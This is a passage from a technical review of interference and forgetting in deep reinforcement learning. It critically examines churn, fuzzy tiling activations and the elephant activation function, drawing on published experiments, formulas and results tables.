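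Liu and colleagues then reduced interference without requiring sparse features. Their agent made several trial updates on different batches from the replay buffer, then moved its actual weights part of the way towards the result. This favours weights from which learning on one batch also helps with others. In Cart-pole and Acrobot, the method lowered interference and improved returns, especially without a target network. Using batches 10 to 40 times as large was much less effective. Applying the method to the whole network also worked better than applying it to only some layers, as Javed and White had done.

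### Sparse, separate and transferable

Low interference on the current task does not guarantee features that will help with the next one. The maze study by Wang and colleagues, in which frozen features of medium sparsity transferred best to new goals, measured three related properties:

- Sparsity is the average fraction of features that are zero.
- Orthogonality is 1 minus the average absolute cosine similarity between the features of different states.
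- Non-interference compares squared temporal-difference errors before and after 64 updates. It takes the worst tenth of the increases and scales the result so that higher values mean less interference.

They measured these properties in 150 encoders and tested each encoder on all 173 goals. For ReLU encoders, they found no clear relation between sparsity and transfer. Some sparse ReLU encoders had high orthogonality and others had low orthogonality, so having many zeros did not guarantee that an encoder used different features for different states. Dead units, which output zero for every state, also increase measured sparsity without helping to separate states.

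Transfer can improve or worsen as features become more orthogonal. Wang and colleagues trained some encoders to predict values for five extra goals as well as the main one. With this extra task, the orthogonality of ReLU features rose from very low to medium and they transferred better, while that of fuzzy-tiling features rose close to the maximum and they transferred worse. The task also changed how similar the features of successive states were, in opposite directions for the two encoders, so orthogonality may not be what changed transfer.

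A larger test used Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, on three Atari games. After training on a game's default mode, Rainbow's features were much sparser and more orthogonal than at random initialisation, although training did not penalise activity. Wang and colleagues then froze these features and found that the features helped new agents learn other modes of the same games. A deep network can therefore develop sparse and reusable features online, but this experiment did not test whether their sparsity caused the transfer.

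### Churn in recent agents

Much recent work studies interference under the name "churn". Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, use the term for uncontrolled changes in a network's outputs for states outside the current training batch. Changes in the values can alter the policy, which can then alter the values again. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) describes this as a cycle that compounds and makes training unstable.

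The cycle can also keep the agent from collecting the experience it needs to recover. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) gives an example from Four Rooms, a small navigation task. A PPO agent changed its policy in response to early, inaccurate value estimates, and the new policy avoided the regions where more data would have corrected them. Value churn and catastrophic forgetting followed around the 80th round of training. An agent that waited for its value estimates to settle before changing its target policy kept visiting those regions and found the optimal route.

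Churn may also reduce plasticity, the ability to keep learning new tasks. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that churn gets worse and the agent loses plasticity as the matrix of tangent kernels between all pairs of inputs loses rank.

An example with two inputs shows the connection. Suppose each input's kernel with itself is 1 and the kernel between them is 0.99. Under gradient descent with a squared-error loss, the network learns changes that both outputs share 199 times as fast as changes that separate them. If the kernel between the inputs reaches 1, the kernel matrix falls to rank 1 and, to first order, the network can no longer separate the outputs. If it is 0, the network learns both kinds of change equally fast.

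Tang and colleagues' remedy, C-CHAIN, reduces churn during training. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes this as suppressing the off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix, which are the kernels between different inputs. Disjoint sparse features are meant to suppress the same entries, but C-CHAIN can do so without requiring most activations to be zero. Tang and colleagues report that C-CHAIN outperformed other methods in a range of continual-learning environments, including simulated robot control and video games.

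*Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* introduces layers that combine a learned pathway with a fixed, parameter-free one, in proportions that depend on the input. Training cannot alter the fixed pathway, so part of the representation stays stable while the rest adapts.

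## Activation functions that are sparse in both value and slope

C-CHAIN suppresses the kernel between different inputs during training. A designer can also build this separation into the activation function, so that a unit responds and passes on a gradient only when its input falls within a narrow range. Fuzzy tiling and the elephant function both do this while still allowing the encoder to learn.

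### Fuzzy tiling

Tile coding divides the raw input space into tiles, so the number of tiles grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. *Fuzzy Tiling Activations* (Pan, Banman and White, 2019) instead divides the range of the weighted sum inside each hidden unit. The number of features grows only in proportion to the number of units, and training still sets the weights that produce each sum.

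Let z be a unit's sum. The designer picks a range that should contain z and divides it into k bins of width δ, with bin i starting at c_i. The distance from z to bin i is

D_i(z) = max(c_i − z, 0) + max(z − δ − c_i, 0),

which is zero when z lies inside the bin. A hard version would output 1 for the bin that contains z and 0 for the others. Those outputs are flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not train the weights that produce z. The fuzzy version also activates bins within a distance η:

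φ_i(z) = 1 − D_i(z) if D_i(z) < η, and 0 if D_i(z) > η.

With four bins of width 0.25 between 0 and 1, the input z = 0.3 is at distances 0.05, 0, 0.2 and 0.45 from the bins. Hard tiling gives (0, 1, 0, 0), while fuzzy tiling with η = 0.25 gives (0.95, 1, 0.8, 0). If z rises by 0.01, the fuzzy output becomes (0.94, 1, 0.81, 0), so its four slopes are −1, 0, 1 and 0.

Pan and colleagues recommend η = δ, the smallest value that guarantees a nonzero slope throughout the range. At most five bins per unit can then be active, and usually three are. The output still jumps at the edges of bins, and the slopes don't reflect these jumps. As z passes 0.5 in the example, the first value drops from 0.75 to 0 and the fourth rises from 0 to 0.75. With δ = η = 2, as in their reinforcement learning experiments, the printed formula can also give negative features. For z = 0.5, the bins on either side of the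 central one have the values 0.5 and −0.5.

### Separate bins, shared weights

If two inputs activate different bins in every unit, their features do not overlap, so the readout term of the kernel is zero. The encoder term can still be nonzero because all of a unit's bins depend on the same incoming weights.

Suppose the unit above has eight bins between 0 and 2, an incoming weight of 1 and a bias of 0. The input 0.3 activates bins 1 to 3, and the input 1.3 activates bins 5 to 7. Let u_i be the readout weight of bin i. The output changes with z at a rate of u₃ − u₁ for the first input and u₇ − u₅ for the second. If both differences are 1, the kernel between the inputs is 0.3 × 1.3 + 1 = 1.39, and the kernel of 0.3 with itself is 3.63. The relative interference is 1.39 / 3.63, or 38%, although the inputs share no active bin.

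Fuzzy tiling therefore protects the readout, but not the weights below it, from interference. Setting η = δ keeps those lower weights trainable everywhere in the range, so any input in the range can change them. In a network with many units, the units' contributions to these updates may partly cancel. The contributions also start small, because Pan and colleagues initialised the readout weights within 0.003 of zero.

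### Learning without a target network

Pan and colleagues tested fuzzy tiling in DQN agents on Mountain Car, Cart-pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander. The second hidden layer had 64 units with 20 bins each, which made 1,280 features. All the agents used a replay buffer. They ran each method 20 times.

Without a target network, plain DQN generally did badly, while DQN with fuzzy tiling did well and, on three of the four tasks, did better than it did with one. This is indirect evidence of weaker coupling between states, since a target network protects against updates that shift their own targets. A ReLU layer with 1,280 units did not match these results, so the larger number of features does not explain them.

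The exception was Lunar Lander, where fuzzy tiling performed about as well as plain DQN. Pan and colleagues traced this to the tiling range of ±20, and fuzzy tiling did much better when they narrowed it to ±1. A range of ±0.1 also worked well on this task, but ±0.01 and ±10 did not. A range that is too wide puts many inputs in the same bins, and one that is too narrow leaves many sums outside it, where the slope is zero.

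Their measurements on Lunar Lander show how much overlap can remain. The last column is the shared fraction divided by the active fraction. Its values are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Features | Active for an input | Shared by two inputs | Share of active features in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy tiling, 40 bins | 7% | 4% | 57% |
| Fuzzy tiling, 20 bins | 14% | 8% | 57% |
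| ℓ1 on activations | 16% | 10% | 63% |
| ℓ2 on activations | 44% | 34% | 77% |
| Gaussian bumps | 99% | 99% | 100% |

If inputs were spread evenly over 20 bins, two random inputs would share about 15% of their active features. Fuzzy tiling guarantees that few features are active, but not that different inputs activate different features.

It also learned more consistently than the other methods in the table, although their tuning is unclear. Pan and colleagues write in the main text that they tuned the alternatives for each task, but they write in the appendix that they chose the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on Mountain Car and used the same ones for the other tasks. In Mountain Car, they compared the loss gradients of random pairs of stored experiences. In the second hidden layer, conflicting gradients opposed each other less strongly with Gaussian bumps than with fuzzy tiling, yet the agent with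 fuzzy tiling learned faster.

A supervised test isolates the effect of correlated data better. Pan and colleagues trained networks to learn sin(2πx²) from one sample at a time, drawn from a region that moved at regular intervals. They narrowed this region to make successive samples more strongly correlated, without changing the long-run distribution of the inputs. The error of ReLU networks began to rise at moderate correlation, while the error of fuzzy-tiling networks rose only slightly even at extreme correlation. A larger ReLU network, with more weights than the fuzzy-tiling network, failed in the same way. On ordinary shuffled image data, fuzzy tiling made little difference. Its error on handwritten digits was 1.22%, compared with 1.38% for ReLU.

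In the maze study by Wang and colleagues, frozen fuzzy-tiling features transferred more consistently, but ReLU features did better on goals very close to the original one. The pattern was the same when the ReLU layer had 640 features, as many as the fuzzy-tiling layer.

### The elephant function

Lan and colleagues designed the elephant function to make both terms of the kernel small. It outputs a single number:

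elephant(x) = h / (1 + |x/a|^d).

Here x is the unit's weighted sum. The curve is a bell centred on zero with height h, and a sets its width, because the value at x = ±a is always h/2. The exponent d sets how sharply the sides fall. With h = 1 and a = 1:

| d | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 | Value at 2 | Steepness at 1 | Steepness at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
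| 4 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 2 | 0.016 |

A larger d flattens the top and tails of the curve but steepens its sides, because the curve still has to rise from 0 to h. The slope at x = ±a has magnitude dh/(4a), which is 25 for the values used in the first experiment below (d = 8 and a = 0.08). As d increases, fewer inputs produce a gradient at a given unit, but those gradients are larger.

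Lan and colleagues call a function sparse if it is close to zero on almost all of the infinite number line. By this definition, the elephant function and its slope are both sparse. The slope of tanh is sparse too, even though they use tanh as an example of a function whose slope causes interference. The definition doesn't account for where a unit's inputs fall. Tanh is steepest around zero, where inputs often lie, and an elephant function with a large enough a would count as sparse while staying active for every realistic input.

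### What the theorem proves

Lan and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer of elephant units, the kernel between two inputs approaches zero as d grows without limit, provided that every unit's weighted sum differs by more than 2a between the two inputs.

In that limit, the bell becomes a rectangular window. A unit outputs 1 if its sum lies between −a and a, and 0 otherwise. If each unit's sums for two inputs are more than 2a apart, they cannot both lie in the window, so no unit is active for both inputs and the readout term is zero.

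The encoder term, by contrast, is zero because a rectangle is flat except at its two edges, so its slope is zero for almost every input. The term therefore vanishes for almost every pair of inputs, however close they are, and even for an input paired with itself. No gradient reaches the hidden weights, so they keep their initial values. The theorem describes a linear approximator on fixed binary features, so it does not show that a network can keep training its encoder without interference. If no window contains any of an input's sums, K(z, z) is also zero and the readout can correct its output only through a bias.

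The distance condition is also very strict, because a single unit can break it. In the sine experiment below, the inputs lie between 0 and 2, the incoming weights start at random values between −1 and 1, and a is 0.08. A unit whose weight is between −0.08 and 0.08 never separates two inputs by more than 0.16. About 80 of the 1,000 units start with weights this small, so almost certainly no pair of inputs meets the condition initially.

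The kernel can still be small when the condition fails. With the initial weights and biases of that experiment, and with rectangular windows, an input shares on average a fraction a/D of its active units with another input at distance D, if D is at least 2a. The shared fraction is 16% at a distance of 0.5 and 8% at a distance of 1. This locality is useful, but it comes from the features rather than the slopes.

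When d is finite, the encoder can learn, but interference can return through its weights. With d = 8 and the same initial weights, the encoder term makes up roughly 13% of the kernel between the input 1 and itself.

### The sine experiment

In this experiment, Lan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to fit sin(πx) from 200 samples. They presented each sample once, in order from x = 0 to x = 2, and made ten Adam updates on it. They then measured the mean squared error over the whole interval, averaged over five runs.

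| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.4729 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4583 |
| ELU | 0.4521 |
| Tanh | 0.4461 |
| Best network with Liu and colleagues' sparsity penalty | 0.4061 |
| Elephant | 0.0081 |

A network that always outputs zero would have an error of 0.5, so the other networks retained almost nothing useful. Lan and colleagues conclude that sparse representations are not enough to prevent forgetting.

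That conclusion requires the penalised network to have had sparse, separate features, but the paper reports no measurement of its activation overlap. There is reason to doubt that the features were sparse and separate, because the penalty acts on a unit's mean activation over a batch. When the batch is a single sample, that mean is the activation for the current input, so the penalty pushes every unit towards a weak response and does not reward using different units for different inputs.

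The initial biases also gave the elephant network an advantage. Lan and colleagues spread its biases evenly between about −2.2 and 2.2, so that different units would respond in different parts of the interval. In the other networks, all the biases started at zero. With zero bias and no negative inputs, each ReLU unit was either on for every positive input or off for all of them. All positive inputs therefore activated the same units, and the ReLU network began as a straight line through the origin.

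Lan and colleagues observed that the networks without elephant units changed almost like linear functions, which they describe as common in over-parameterised networks. For ReLU, the zero biases are a simpler explanation. With the initial weights, the encoder term contributes only about 0.2% of the ReLU network's kernel at the input 1, so the network's early interference came almost entirely from overlapping activations, the problem that sparse features are meant to solve.

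The experiment shows that a network with narrow, well-spread units can learn from ordered data, but it does not isolate the benefit of sparse slopes. A ReLU network with spread biases would be a fairer baseline, and an elephant network with a frozen hidden layer would show how much it helps to train that layer.

In another test, Lan and colleagues took networks that had already learned the sine curve, changed the target at x = 1.5 from −1 to −1.5, and trained on that point alone. Both the ReLU and elephant networks learned the new value, but the ReLU network's output changed across the whole interval, while the elephant network's changed mainly near 1.5. Unequal starting biases matter less in this test, but it had no sparse baseline.

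### Image classification

Lan and Mahmood also trained classifiers on two classes at a time, in a single pass, without stored examples or signals at task boundaries. They used elephant units only in the last hidden layer. The table compares fully connected networks that differ in their activation function.

| Data and hidden units | ReLU | Elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, 1,000 | 66.5% | 72.3% |
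| Split MNIST, 10,000 | 62.1% | 80.2% |
| Split CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 17.3% | 23.9% |
| Pretrained features, CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 69.7% | 75.5% |
| Pretrained features, CIFAR-100, 1,000 | 15.7% | 39.1% |
| Pretrained features, CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 42.5% | 44.9% |
| Pretrained features, Tiny ImageNet, 10,000 | 24.9% | 24.1% |
| Pretrained features, Tiny ImageNet, 100,000 | 26.4% | 35.0% |

On Split MNIST, extra units improved the elephant network but not the ReLU network. More units allow narrow responses to cover the data more finely, which may also explain why the benefit on Tiny ImageNet appeared only with 100,000 units. Both networks did poorly on CIFAR-10 without pretraining, given that a network could get 20% by remembering only the last two classes. Changing the activation function also did not help ConvMixer, a deeper convolutional network, which stayed at about 10%, the accuracy expected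 from guessing.

With 10,000 units, the fly model's fixed random encoder did better than the elephant network on Split MNIST and on the pretrained features of both CIFAR datasets. The fly model's learning rule also protects the weights of other classes, so the gap does not isolate the harm from training the encoder.

### Small replay buffers and Atari games

In reinforcement learning, Lan and colleagues first tested DQN on Mountain Car, Acrobot, Catcher and Pixelcopter. They varied the replay buffer from 10,000 steps down to 32, the size of one training batch. With the smallest buffer, every update uses only the latest 32 steps, so it hardly mixes old experience with new.

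The elephant agents kept performing well as the buffer shrank, while agents with the other five activation functions got much worse. In Lan and Mahmood's earlier version of the test, elephant agents with 32 stored steps roughly matched ReLU agents with 10,000 on every task except Pixelcopter. The researchers chose the best learning rate for each combination of function and buffer size, but used one width, a = 0.2, for all elephant agents. These results are the strongest evidence that the complete elephant design reduces forgetting.

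They then trained DQN and Rainbow on ten Atari games with a buffer of a million steps. In DQN, elephant units had a higher mean score than ReLU in eight games, the same score in Bowling and a lower one in Double Dunk. In Rainbow, they scored higher in five games and lower in five, with some narrow differences. In Phoenix, Rainbow scored 26,033 with elephant units and 6,442 with ReLU, and a lead that large can substantially raise an average over ten games.

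A large buffer should hide most forgetting, as Lan and colleagues themselves point out, so better protection may not be the only reason for the gains. The elephant networks differed from the others in several ways:

- Layer normalisation kept the inputs to the narrow bells in a suitable range.
- Each unit could learn its own width and height.
- The initial biases were spread out, except in Rainbow.

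The paper describes layer normalisation only as part of the elephant setup. Ziomek and colleagues proved that normalisation alone can limit the kernel in wide ReLU networks, so a ReLU network with the same normalisation would have been a useful control. The gains were less consistent in Rainbow, where the biases kept their usual starting values, but Rainbow differs from DQN in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the biases.

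The comparison with fuzzy tiling is also weak. Lan and colleagues used its original range of −20 to 20, which Pan and colleagues had found too wide for Lunar Lander. With DQN, fuzzy tiling scored below ReLU in eight of the ten Atari games, but a narrower range might have changed this result.

To check for interference directly, Lan and colleagues sampled 32 training examples from each game and calculated the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of every pair. The similarities between different examples were near zero for elephant networks and often clearly nonzero for ReLU networks. The gradients covered all the trained layers, including the convolutional layers, which still used ReLU. These results therefore address a gap in the theorem, which covers only one hidden layer. But they don't show whether normalisation, spread biases or sparse slopes produced the low similarity, and an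 agent can have low similarity because it has memorised its data.

### Tuning and policy-gradient methods

The width a needs careful tuning. In a separate test with DQN, the best value was around 0.1 for Battlezone and 1.2 for Q*bert. Lan and colleagues have no principled way to choose a, and suggest that the best value depends on the data and layer sizes. Performance was less sensitive to d, and small values generally worked well.

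Elephant units brought no clear overall benefit in methods that train a policy directly. With PPO, they did better than the default tanh on most of six simulated robot tasks. With soft actor-critic (SAC), they matched ReLU on four tasks, did slightly worse on one and did much better on Swimmer. Neither activation was better overall when SAC's buffer was reduced from a million steps to 10,000. On a real robot arm, SAC learned faster with elephant units than with ReLU when the buffer held 2,000 steps, and about equally fast when it held 200,000.

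These agents may not have had sparse features. Their elephant units had widths of 0.8 for PPO and 1 for SAC, compared with 0.1 in the Atari experiments. If a unit's inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a window of ±0.1 contains 8% of them and a window of ±1 contains 68%. The results show that elephant units do not always help policy-gradient methods, but they provide little evidence about truly sparse units.

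The official code is public in qlan3's repository *Elephant Activation Function*. All the elephant results above come from the group that designed the function.

### The cost of flat regions

An activation function that is flat over most of its range protects old outputs by blocking gradients, but this can also prevent a unit from learning something new. Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, studied this problem in eleven common functions, though not in the elephant function. Every ten epochs, they multiplied all the units' inputs by a factor between 0.25 and 2 for one epoch, then measured how many units had slopes below 0.001 and whether those units recovered.

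The wider a function's flat regions, the more often it failed to recover (correlation 0.84). Sigmoid and tanh, which are flat on both sides, failed in about half of the runs. Functions with a constant nonzero slope for negative inputs failed in about 13%.

Lillo and Cheney measured flatness over inputs from −100 to 100. Tanh is flat over about 96% of that range, and an elephant function with a = 0.2 and d = 4 is flat over nearly 99%. If flatter functions are more likely to get stuck, elephant units would be at high risk after a large shift in their inputs. Layer normalisation should reduce this risk by keeping inputs near the bell-shaped part of the function, so it may be essential to the design. Lan and Mahmood found that using elephant units in every layer lowered accuracy, and they suspected a loss of plasticity.

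Lillo and Cheney's accuracy results favour a design with little sparsity. When they trained a network on the classes of CIFAR-100 in groups, the best function was a leaky ReLU with a randomly varying slope for negative inputs, which reached 33%, compared with 24% for ReLU. When they trained on all the classes together, the two differed by less than two percentage points. Sigmoid and tanh recovered poorly from shocks but scored 25% and 26% on the grouped classes, slightly above ReLU.
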